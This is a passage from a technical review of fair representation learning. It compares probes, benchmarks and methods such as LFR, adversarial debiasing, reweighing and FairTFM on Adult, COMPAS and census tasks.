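Recent probes of models trained on Adult show that the two goals can be far apart. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that divides the representation into two parts, one to collect information about S and the other to make predictions. The paper compares this method with several existing ones, using settings that kept at least 95% of the ordinary model's performance on validation data. For FairSplit, the probes used only the prediction part.

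| Method, on Adult | Parity gap, usual cut-off | Parity gap, worst cut-off | Linear probe for sex | Neural probe for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 19.4 points | 36.6 points | 71.7% | 79.1% |
| Adversarial training | 6.1 points | 16.7 points | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| Penalty on predictions (prejudice remover) | 3.6 points | 19.1 points | 71.0% | 79.3% |
| FairSplit | 1.0 point | 19.8 points | 60.5% | 78.5% |

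The probe scores are balanced accuracies. Adversarial training reduced the usual gap by about two-thirds but left sex at least as easy to recover as before, as would be expected of an output-only adversary. Since the neural probe scored 80.1%, a vendor could use the same representation to build a classifier with a gap of 60 points.

Z must carry some information about sex if it is to predict income, because the base rates for men and women differ by 19.8 points in these data. A representation that recorded only each person's income label would let a probe reach about 60%. The neural probes scored far higher.

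The weak-classifier explanation probably does not account for all of this, because the models still ranked people by income nearly as well as the ordinary model did. The cut-off also matters. Shkabrii and colleagues report that predicted scores on Adult cluster in a narrow range below 0.5, so FairSplit's gap at the usual cut-off is only one point partly because it selects few people. At the worst cut-off, its gap was nearly 20 points.

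The linear probe alone would have been misleading about FairSplit, and more so on COMPAS, where S combined gender and age into four groups and guessing scores 25%. A linear probe scored 25.3% on FairSplit's representation, which would suggest that S had been completely hidden, but a neural probe reached 35.2%. For a model with adversarial training, the neural probe reached 47.8%, almost the same as the 48.5% for a model without any fairness term.

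### A theorem about deterministic networks

Cerrato and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect exact representations to reveal S. They consider a network in which each layer computes

$$\phi(x) = \sigma(Ax+b)$$

where A is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants and σ is a one-to-one function such as tanh, which never gives the same output for two different inputs. Their theorem states that every layer's output Z keeps all the information about S that was in the features:

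$$I(Z;S) = I(X;S)$$

The proof treats each layer as one-to-one. If it is, someone who knows the network could work back from Z to X. Calculating Z from X cannot add information about S, and neither can calculating X from Z, so the two amounts must be equal. (Cerrato and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing entropies.)

But the layer may not be one-to-one even if σ is, because the matrix A can map different inputs to the same value before σ is applied. If every weight in A is zero, everyone gets the same representation, Z = σ(b), which contains no information about S even if X did. The theorem is therefore false as stated.

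It can also fail for a useful representation. An example is the toy data from the first section, with both u and S given to the network as features. With weights of 1 and −1, the output is Z = tanh(u − S). The network is deterministic and tanh is one-to-one. X reveals S completely, since S is one of the features, but Z is independent of S and still helps to predict ability. A person with u = 3 and S = 1 gets the same Z as a person with u = 2 and S = 0, which contradicts the claim by Cerrato and colleagues that different inputs always get different representations, even when Z has fewer dimensions than X.

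The theorem holds if every layer is one-to-one, which requires each layer to have at least as many outputs as inputs and weights that don't cancel out differences between inputs. It doesn't cover most encoders, because they narrow at some layer, or LFR when there are fewer prototypes than features.

In exact arithmetic, a trained encoder usually keeps some trace of S. A matrix with arbitrary weights almost always maps the finitely many different records in a dataset to different outputs, even if the outputs have fewer dimensions than the records. Two different records share an output only if the weights take particular exact values, such as 1 and −1, which gradient training rarely produces.

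The experiments suggest that the theorem does not give the main reason adversarial training fails. Cerrato and colleagues also ran the adversarial classifier with ReLU, which is not one-to-one because it turns every negative input into zero. Their theorem does not apply to that network, but the probes still predicted S, about equally well at every value of γ. They explain such cases differently. If the features are discrete, the true mutual information between Z and S changes only in jumps as the weights change, so its gradient gives no direction for improvement. This makes it hard to minimise mutual information directly, but an adversary's cross-entropy does change smoothly, so adversarial training more likely fails because the adversary has not learned to predict S as well as a probe can.

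### Faint traces, rounding and noise

A representation can contain enough information to determine S exactly, but in a form that is almost impossible to use. Suppose u is a test score in whole points, and group 1's scores have the same distribution as group 0's, shifted up by one point. The encoder Z = u − S would hide S perfectly. If training instead produces Z = u − 0.999S, everyone in group 0 has a whole number and everyone in group 1 has a whole number plus 0.001.

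A vendor who knew to look at the third decimal place could identify everyone's group. A logistic regression would do hardly better than guessing, because it could use only the 0.001 difference between the groups' averages. A rule that separates the groups has to switch its prediction at every whole number, which is hard for a network to learn from examples. Balunović and colleagues point out that the best attacker is generally discontinuous, so a method that guards only against smooth attackers, as Feng and colleagues' critic does, can miss this kind of leak.

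Rounding Z to one decimal place makes the two groups identical in this example. Computers already round numbers, but usually to about seven significant digits or more, which would preserve a difference of 0.001 unless the scores were very large. The methods whose probes came close to chance round much more coarsely. Rounding cannot hide S by itself, since a single unit that is on for group 1 and off for group 0 is as coarse as possible and still reveals S completely. It removes the small differences that remain after a fairness penalty has removed the large ones, which would explain why the probes came close to chance only at high γ.

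Adding random noise has a similar effect. If the regulator adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each Z in the example, the largest parity gap any vendor could produce falls from 100 percentage points to at most 0.4. Scores that differ by several points remain useful. But noise only hides differences that are small compared with it. If group 1's values were half a point above whole numbers, a vendor could still identify almost everyone's group despite the same noise.

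Noise also loses much of its effect if the vendor can collect several noisy copies of the same record, because averaging them cancels much of the noise. With 50 copies, the limit in the example rises from 0.4 to 2.8 points. *FairNVT* (2026), which adds noise to representations of images, found that sensitive information was easier to recover when attackers averaged 5 or 50 copies. A regulator who relies on noise should therefore add it once per person and reuse the result, as with randomly drawn prototypes.

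But faint traces of this kind cannot explain the results for adversarial training. A logistic regression recovered attributes of the mice, and a linear probe identified sex on Adult with 80% balanced accuracy. Those representations contained large, simple differences between the groups, which a better-trained adversary should have detected.

### One classifier, or a representation for others

If an organisation makes one decision with its own classifier, a recoverable S does not in itself violate demographic parity. The organisation can measure the gap in its decisions directly, at the cut-off it uses, and should measure it again whenever it changes the cut-off or retrains the final layer. It may not need a fair representation. Cerrato and colleagues say that other methods are easier to understand, and that adjusting decisions afterwards is provably optimal if the organisation may use S at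 that stage. They see the ability to share Z safely as the only advantage unique to fair representations.

A regulator who shares Z loses that advantage if a probe can recover S. The harm depends partly on the vendor. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that to single out members of a group, a vendor usually has to know S for some people and match them to their representations. Many vendors could do this. For example, a bank often knows the sex and age of its existing customers. A vendor that only wants accuracy doesn't need to know S, but its classifier may still use traces of S if they help to predict Y.

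An honest vendor and a malicious one can get very different results from the same representation. Shkabrii and colleagues trained FairSplit on photographs of celebrities, with gender as S, to predict whether a person had high cheekbones. They then froze the representation and trained a new linear classifier on it, without using gender, to predict whether the person was young. This classifier had a parity gap of 9.1 points, compared with 21.4 for one trained on an ordinary representation, so an honest vendor using a linear model would have made fairer decisions. But a neural probe could recover gender from FairSplit's representation with 97% balanced accuracy, which would let a malicious vendor reach a gap of 94 points.

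A regulator should therefore test several kinds of probe, including flexible ones, on people whose data was not used in training. The best score gives a lower bound on the largest gap a vendor could produce, but only a certified bound gives an upper limit. If the best probe reaches 80%, it would be prudent to release the representation only to vendors the regulator would trust with S itself.

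## Independent benchmarks

Organisations that want to use LFR or adversarial training usually take the code from a software library, as do most researchers who compare methods they did not invent. These researchers test the methods on more datasets than the inventors did and have less reason to favour one method. But each benchmark tests particular implementations, and its choices about tuning and measurement can change which method looks best.

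### LFR against an output-only adversary

Cerrato and colleagues found that LFR and adversarial training offered about the same trade-off between accuracy and fair decisions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) got a worse result for LFR in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They compared 17 methods on eight tasks, each pairing a dataset with a sensitive attribute, such as the Adult dataset with the attribute sex. They used seven classifiers (logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks) and repeated every test on 50 random splits of the data. The table gives average ranks among the 17 methods, where 1 is best.

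| Measure | LFR | Output-only adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 2 | 10 |
| Gap in true and false positive rates | 2 | 13 |
| Gap in overall error rates | 15 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 14 | 5 |
| Accuracy averaged over the two labels | 16 | 8 |

LFR significantly improved fairness in 71% of cases, more than any other method, where a case is a combination of task, classifier and measure. It also reduced predictive performance the most, with a large drop in 89% of cases. The adversarial method preserved accuracy much better but improved fairness in no more than half of cases.

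LFR's ranks resemble those of a classifier that gives almost everyone the same decision. Such a classifier has almost no gap between groups in demographic parity or in true and false positive rates. But its accuracy averaged over the two labels is close to 50%, and its overall error rates differ between groups by roughly the difference in base rates, which is about 20 points on Adult. This would explain why LFR ranked near the top on two measures of fairness and near the bottom on a third.

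Chen and colleagues used a baseline called Fairea to identify methods that merely throw information away. It replaces a randomly chosen share of an ordinary model's decisions with the most common label. For example, the ordinary model that Zhang and colleagues trained on Adult had 86.0% accuracy and a parity gap of 17.2 points. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time. Replacing half of the model's decisions with "low income" would give an accuracy of about 81% and a gap of 8.6 points. A method that leaves a gap of 8.6 points has to be more than 81% accurate to count as a good trade-off.

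Chen and colleagues then counted how often each method had the best trade-off on each task. Ties count for every method involved.

| Task | LFR best | Output-only adversary best |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0% | 15% |
| Adult, race | 0% | 23% |
| COMPAS, sex | 0% | 0% |
| COMPAS, race | 8% | 63% |
| German credit, sex | 34% | 0% |
| German credit, age | 34% | 0% |
| Bank marketing, age | 3% | 0% |
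| Medical survey, race | 0% | 28% |
| Average | 10% | 16% |

Almost all of LFR's successes came from German credit, which is a poor test. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, left this dataset out of their benchmark, objecting that it has only 1,000 records, dates from 1973 to 1975, and has coding problems that make it impossible to recover people's sex accurately. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, don't recommend it for fairness tests either. With sex as S, they measured a parity gap of 7.4 points for an ordinary model, with a standard deviation of 4.4. They also advise against the bank marketing data. Without these three tasks, LFR's average falls to 2% and the adversary's rises to 26%.

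Fairway did best overall, ahead of both LFR and the adversarial method, but it had the best trade-off in only 30% of cases. It removes ambiguous training records and then tunes the model for accuracy and fairness together. Reweighing, a much simpler method, was the most dependable. It beat the Fairea baseline or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of cases.

Reweighing gives each training record a weight based on its combination of group S and label Y. The weight is the share of records that combination would have if S and Y were independent, divided by its actual share. In Kamiran and Calders' example, an employer hired four of five men and two of five women. If hiring were independent of sex, hired women would be 30% of the applicants instead of 20%, so each of them gets a weight of 1.5. Hired men get 0.75, rejected women 0.67 and rejected men 2, which makes the weighted hiring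 rate 60% for both sexes. Reweighing doesn't change features or labels, and Chen and colleagues think this is why it reduces accuracy so little.

### What the labels in these tables stand for

Chen and colleagues took both LFR and the adversarial method from AIF360, an IBM toolkit. AIF360's "adversarial debiasing" is the output-only method of Zhang and colleagues, not ALFR or LAFTR. The comparison is therefore between LFR, which produces a reusable representation, and a method that doesn't, and it gives no direct evidence about ALFR. The same label can mean something else in other studies. For instance, the adversarial methods that Han and colleagues tested all use gradient reversal.

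The LFR code in the AIF360 toolkit, which the documentation credits to a third party's repository, is not the inventors' own. Its defaults are 5 prototypes and weights of 0.01 on reconstruction, 1 on prediction and 50 on parity. In 2013, Zemel and colleagues tried parity weights of up to 10, and between 10 and 30 prototypes in their supplementary experiments.

Only the ratios between the weights affect the solution, so the toolkit's parity weight of 50 can't be compared directly with a weight of 10. Dividing the toolkit's weights by 5 gives 0.002, 0.2 and 10. If both versions average the terms of the loss in the same way, this is close to the most parity-friendly combination that Zemel and colleagues tried, which had weights of 0.1 on prediction and 10 on parity. The more important difference is that Zemel and colleagues chose among 30 combinations for each dataset, while a user who accepts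 the defaults gets the same one every time.

The default parity weight of 50 leaves little room for imbalance. On Adult, predicting the base rate for everyone gives a cross-entropy of about 0.56 nats per person, so even a perfect predictor could lower the prediction loss by only 0.56. A rise of 0.011 in the parity term would cancel that gain. Using only five prototypes probably also favors parity over accuracy, since Zemel and colleagues found that fewer prototypes made LFR fairer but less accurate. Chen and colleagues don't state their LFR settings, but if they used the defaults, its high rank for parity and low rank for accuracy are roughly as expected.

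When the toolkit transforms a dataset, it also predicts a new label for each person, with a default cut-off of 0.5. A classifier trained on the transformed features and labels therefore learns to imitate LFR's predictions. Only about a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, so if a strong parity weight draws the scores together, nearly everyone could fall below 0.5. The classifier would then learn to predict low incomes for almost everyone, whatever information the prototype weights still contained.

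Chen and colleagues, Cruz and Hardt, and Cerrato and colleagues all used the AIF360 implementation of LFR, so their results for LFR are less independent than they seem, because a quirk in the code could have affected all three. The documentation may not help a user notice such a quirk. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) searched several toolkits' documentation for basic facts about each method. For LFR in AIF360, they could not find which types of dataset it accepts or a clear statement of whether it handles more than two groups.

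*AI Fairness 360* (2018) reports the toolkit developers' own evaluation, which included both LFR and adversarial debiasing. The developers prepared the data differently for adversarial debiasing than for most of the other methods, so a difference between its results and LFR's could come from the data preparation.

### How the same method can win or lose

Zhao and Gordon's results on Adult show how much the weight on the adversary can affect a comparison. Their network had 84.1% accuracy and a gap of 19.0 points with a weight of 0.1, 83.4% and 3.2 points with a weight of 5, and 79.9% and 2.8 points with a weight of 50. A hypothetical rival method with 82% accuracy and a gap of 6 points would look much fairer than the adversary at a weight of 0.1, worse on both measures at 5, and more accurate at 50. A trade-off curve would show that the adversary can beat this rival, while a result at a single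 weight might not.

The ranks that Chen and colleagues report have the same limitation. LFR tended to be fairer but less accurate than the output-only adversary. A lower parity weight might have brought LFR's accuracy closer to the adversary's, but it is unclear which method would then have had the smaller gap. The Fairea baseline helps because it gives some credit for a good trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but it does not show how a method would have performed with other settings.

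The number of settings a researcher tries also matters. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores for accuracy minus parity gap vary across settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of 50 random settings will typically score more than 4 points above the average setting. A researcher who tunes one method this way and runs the other with its defaults will usually find a sizeable difference where none exists. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) argues more broadly that fairness methods are so sensitive to their settings, random seeds and feature selection that a uniform test setup can favour some of them unfairly.

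Changing the final classifier can also reverse a result, so findings from one classifier may not hold for another. The correlation remover, a pre-processing method, linearly transforms the features to remove their linear correlation with S. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, it worked best with logistic regression, which can use only linear relationships. With XGBoost, a more flexible model that combines many decision trees, it made decisions considerably less fair when S was gender.

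Ordinary data preparation can affect results more than the choice of method. Han and colleagues found that the accuracies reported on Adult differed by up to 17 percentage points across five papers, including those that introduced LFR, ALFR, VFAE and LAFTR. In the author-run comparisons, fair methods often differed by only a point or two, so ranking methods by numbers from separate papers is close to meaningless.

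### Adversarial methods under harder conditions

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) focuses on neural representations and does not test LFR. Reddy and colleagues trained about 3,000 models, using four variants of LAFTR, two variants of CFAIR, and FFVAE. CFAIR, proposed by Zhao, Coston and colleagues, trains one adversary for each value of Y. FFVAE puts the information about S in a separate part of the representation, which a user can discard. A 2019 benchmark by Friedler and colleagues had compared pre-, in- and post-processing methods, but Reddy and colleagues wanted a systematic test of deep learning.

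One benchmark used Adult, with age as S, and a set of handwritten digits with controllable properties. The digit task was to tell even numbers from odd ones, with background colour (blue or red) as S. The researchers made blue backgrounds either rare in the training data or much more common among odd digits than even ones. Both changes made all the methods less fair, and the correlation between colour and label did more harm than the rarity of blue backgrounds.

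Reddy and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of a group's small share of the data from that of its small number of examples. At the most extreme setting, only one training image in a thousand had a blue background. When they enlarged the whole dataset up to a thousandfold and kept the proportions the same, LAFTR's results improved, but an ordinary network benefited little from the extra images. A shortage of examples therefore seems to have been a large part of the problem for LAFTR. This may help a regulator who can collect more data about a small group but can't change its share of the population.

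LAFTR and CFAIR often did slightly better than FFVAE, and LAFTR varied least between random seeds. Reddy and colleagues tried the output-only adversary but dropped it because it remained unstable even after an extensive search for good settings. Chen and colleagues got usable results from the AIF360 version, so the instability may depend on the data or the implementation.

The results are less informative about the trade-off between accuracy and parity, because Reddy and colleagues report each method's best value on each measure separately, chosen on the test set. If a method reached 84% accuracy with a gap of 15 points at one setting, and 76% accuracy with no gap at another, it would appear to have 84% accuracy and no gap. They acknowledge that the reported values can come from different settings, and chose this approach to give each method the benefit of the doubt. This strengthens the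 evidence for any unfairness that remains, but it hides how much accuracy a method loses when it reduces the gap.

Their test sets also contain equal numbers of people for each combination of S and Y, so both groups have the same base rate. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds then also satisfies demographic parity, so the 18-point gap in the first section's equalized-odds example would disappear on a balanced test set. Some of the Adult test sets were also very small. The smallest had 208 people, so the standard error of the gap would be about 7 points if half of each group were selected.

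Han and colleagues ran a larger benchmark, with 45,079 experiments on tables and photographs, but it covered only in-processing methods and so left out LFR. A penalty called HSIC, which uses kernels to measure how strongly two variables depend on each other, gave the best trade-off. Like the MMD in VFAE, it is a fixed formula that needs no second network. For most methods, raising the weight on fairness made decisions fairer and less accurate in a reasonably predictable way. Adversarial debiasing was the exception, which is consistent with the unstable training already reported by its inventors and later researchers.

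### Adult's threshold and the newer census tasks

Many of these comparisons depend on Adult, whose data come from 1994. Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt, John Miller and Ludwig Schmidt argued in *Retiring Adult* (2021) that researchers should replace it. They criticized, among other things, the $50,000 threshold that turns income into a yes-or-no label. In Zhao and Gordon's version of the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than this, so the task is mostly to identify the highest-paid women and a much larger upper group of men.

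The income threshold affects how hard it is to achieve parity, even with the same people and features. If the logarithm of income is normally distributed with the same spread for both sexes, the shares above $50,000 imply that women's average is 0.7 standard deviations below men's. Moving the threshold to the overall median would then raise the difference in base rates from 20 points to about 28, while moving it to a level that only 5% of men exceed would lower the difference to 4 points. A fair classifier would have to depart much further from the recorded labels at the median than at $50,000, so a method's apparent loss of accuracy partly reflects an arbitrary choice of threshold.

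The threshold can also easily hide a loss of information. On Adult, predicting a low income for everyone is right about 75% of the time, and Han and colleagues' ordinary model was right 85% of the time. A representation that had lost all useful information would therefore reduce accuracy by only about 10 points.

Ding and colleagues proposed five tasks based on the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* describes the labels, and the sizes are for the 2018 data that Cruz and Hardt used.

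| Task | Label to predict | Records |
|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000, among working people over 16 | 1.6 million |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance, among people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 | 1.1 million |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year earlier, among people aged 18 to 35 | 0.6 million |
| ACSEmployment | Whether a person has a job | 2.3 million |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | 1.4 million |

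ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 threshold, but the threshold is less extreme because incomes have risen since 1994. In Han and colleagues' version, about 41% of people exceed it. A constant prediction is right 59% of the time and an ordinary model 82%, so losing all useful information would lower accuracy by 23 points, compared with 10 on Adult. A method that barely uses the features will therefore look much worse here than it does there.

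Some of the new tasks are poor tests of fairness. Han and colleagues found that an ordinary model on ACSEmployment had a parity gap of only 0.6 points by gender and 1.4 points by race. They advise against using this task, because a method can hardly improve on a model already this close to parity. On ACSIncome, the gaps were 9.1 and 9.8 points and varied little between runs.

### Adjusting the cut-offs afterwards

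Cruz and Hardt used these five tasks and a medical survey to test whether complicated fairness methods do better than a simple form of post-processing that gives each group its own cut-off on an ordinary model's scores.

For demographic parity, using a separate cut-off for each group is hard to beat. Suppose a model gives everyone's true probability of having a positive label, and the rule must select the same share of each group. If the rule selects someone with a probability of 55% but rejects someone in the same group with a probability of 60%, swapping them leaves both groups' selection rates unchanged and adds 0.1 expected correct decisions. The most accurate rule therefore selects everyone above a cut-off, which can differ between groups. A learned representation can do better only if the original scores are poor or the decision-maker can't use the sensitive attribute S.

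Cruz and Hardt tested equalized odds instead, where the calculation is more complicated and exact equality can require making some decisions at random. They measured the largest difference in true or false positive rates between any two groups, usually with four racial groups. For each task they trained 1,000 models, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of method and classifier. Four of these combinations used LFR from AIF360, for a total of 200 LFR models per task. They did not test any adversarial methods.

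To compare the methods fairly, Cruz and Hardt had to account for differences between the underlying models. Suppose boosted trees trained with a fairness constraint have 80% accuracy, and a logistic regression with adjusted cut-offs has 77% at the same level of fairness. The difference might come entirely from the use of boosted trees, not from the fairness constraint. Cruz and Hardt therefore reverse each method's fairness adjustment by choosing the cut-offs that make its scores most accurate, with no fairness constraint. They call this "unprocessing". They then take the model with the most accurate unprocessed decisions and adjust its cut-offs to every level of fairness.

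This one model matched or beat all the others on every task, within the margin of statistical error. LFR could make error rates nearly equal, but only with a large loss of accuracy. On the two tasks that Cruz and Hardt show in most detail, none of the 200 LFR models combined high accuracy with low unfairness as the better methods did. This is stronger evidence against LFR than Chen and colleagues' ranks, because Cruz and Hardt varied LFR's settings and combined it with strong classifiers. But they used the same LFR implementation, and they tested equalized odds, which LFR isn't designed to achieve.

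Fairness methods can still improve a model's scores. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate underlying model was trained with a fairness method, which in two cases was the correlation remover. Cruz and Hardt argue that any such improvement shows up as better scores, which can then be used with adjusted cut-offs.

Adjusted cut-offs don't help a regulator who wants to release data, and Cruz and Hardt did not test data release. For a bank that makes its own loan decisions with S available, their results and the argument for parity both suggest starting with a good ordinary model and adjusting its cut-offs. A bank that can't use S when it makes decisions could try reweighing or a penalty such as HSIC. Both are simpler than adversarial training and did well in independent tests.

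### Fair tabular foundation models

The newest learned representations come from tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many different tables. A user supplies labelled examples along with the new cases, and the model makes predictions without further training. In August 2026, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* introduced FairTFM, which adds a gradient reversal layer to this design. FairTFM was trained on 300,000 artificial datasets. In each one, a randomly chosen feature served as S, and an adversary tried to predict it from the representation. A bank could then mark sex as sensitive in its examples and get fairer predictions without retraining the model and without needing the sex of new applicants.

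The method's inventors ran this test, but it is unusually broad. It covers 120 tasks, which combine the five census problems with three sensitive attributes and eight US states. The numbers after FairTFM's name are the weights on the adversary's loss.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, no fairness term | 77.0% | 12.1 points |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 11.6 points |
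| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 points |
| FairTFM, 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 points |
| FairTFM, 10 | 71.1% | 6.3 points |
| FairTFM, 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 points |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 4.3 points |

FairPFN is an earlier foundation model designed for a causal definition of fairness. In this table, it has a smaller gap than the fairest version of FairTFM and is slightly more accurate. According to the FairTFM paper, some versions saved earlier in training have both a smaller gap and higher accuracy than FairPFN, but a user would need validation data to find them. FairTFM is also better than FairPFN at ranking people by their chance of a positive label.

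Small differences between these gaps mean little. Each task has between 3,500 and 12,000 people, with a fifth of them in the test set. With two groups of equal size and a selection rate of 40% in each, a classifier with no true gap would still show an average gap of 1.6 to 3 percentage points by chance, because the measure ignores the sign of the difference.

FairTFM is about 4 points less accurate than TabPFNv2.5, but most of this difference may come from its much smaller network, nanoTabPFN, rather than from fairness training. Cruz and Hardt unprocessed their models because differences between base models confound comparisons like this one. On ten of the tasks, nanoTabPFN without a fairness term was about as accurate as FairTFM with a weight of 0.7, and had larger gaps. This suggests that fairness training can reduce the gaps with little loss of accuracy, but the larger network would have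 to be tested to see whether the result holds there.

FairTFM's representations also worked better than LFR's as inputs to other classifiers. FairTFM's inventors tested this on ACSIncome data from Alabama, using a version of LFR from Fairlearn, a different toolkit. They varied LFR's trade-off parameter only from 0.01 to 1, whereas Zemel and colleagues had tried parity weights up to 10. A wider search might have found fairer versions of LFR, although the two parameters may not have the same scale.

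The probe results are more encouraging for adversarial training than most earlier ones. On the same Alabama data, probes predicted S from the original features with an average AUC of 0.783, where 0.5 is guessing. FairTFM with a weight of 25 lowered this to 0.542, which still allows a parity gap of at least 4 points, compared with at least 34 points for the original features.

The exponentiated gradient method, which is older and simpler than FairTFM, remains competitive when the aim is fair decisions. It trains a series of ordinary classifiers, reweighting the training data each time to reduce unfairness, and then combines them. On 12 tasks from older datasets, it reduced XGBoost's average parity gap from 10.0 to 6.2 points while lowering accuracy only from 78.0% to 77.7%. FairTFM with a weight of 0.7 had a smaller gap of 4.9 points but a lower accuracy of 75.2%. FairTFM's main advantage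 is convenience, since the exponentiated gradient method needs new training for every task and fairness criterion.

The experiments don't include adjusted cut-offs, which would be the most demanding comparison where S is available. Suppose a bank closed TabPFNv2.5's 12-point gap by changing 6% of the decisions in each of two equal groups. If those borderline decisions were originally right 60% of the time, accuracy would fall by 1.2 points, to about 76%. By this rough estimate, a model with no fairness training would be well ahead of every version of FairTFM in the table.
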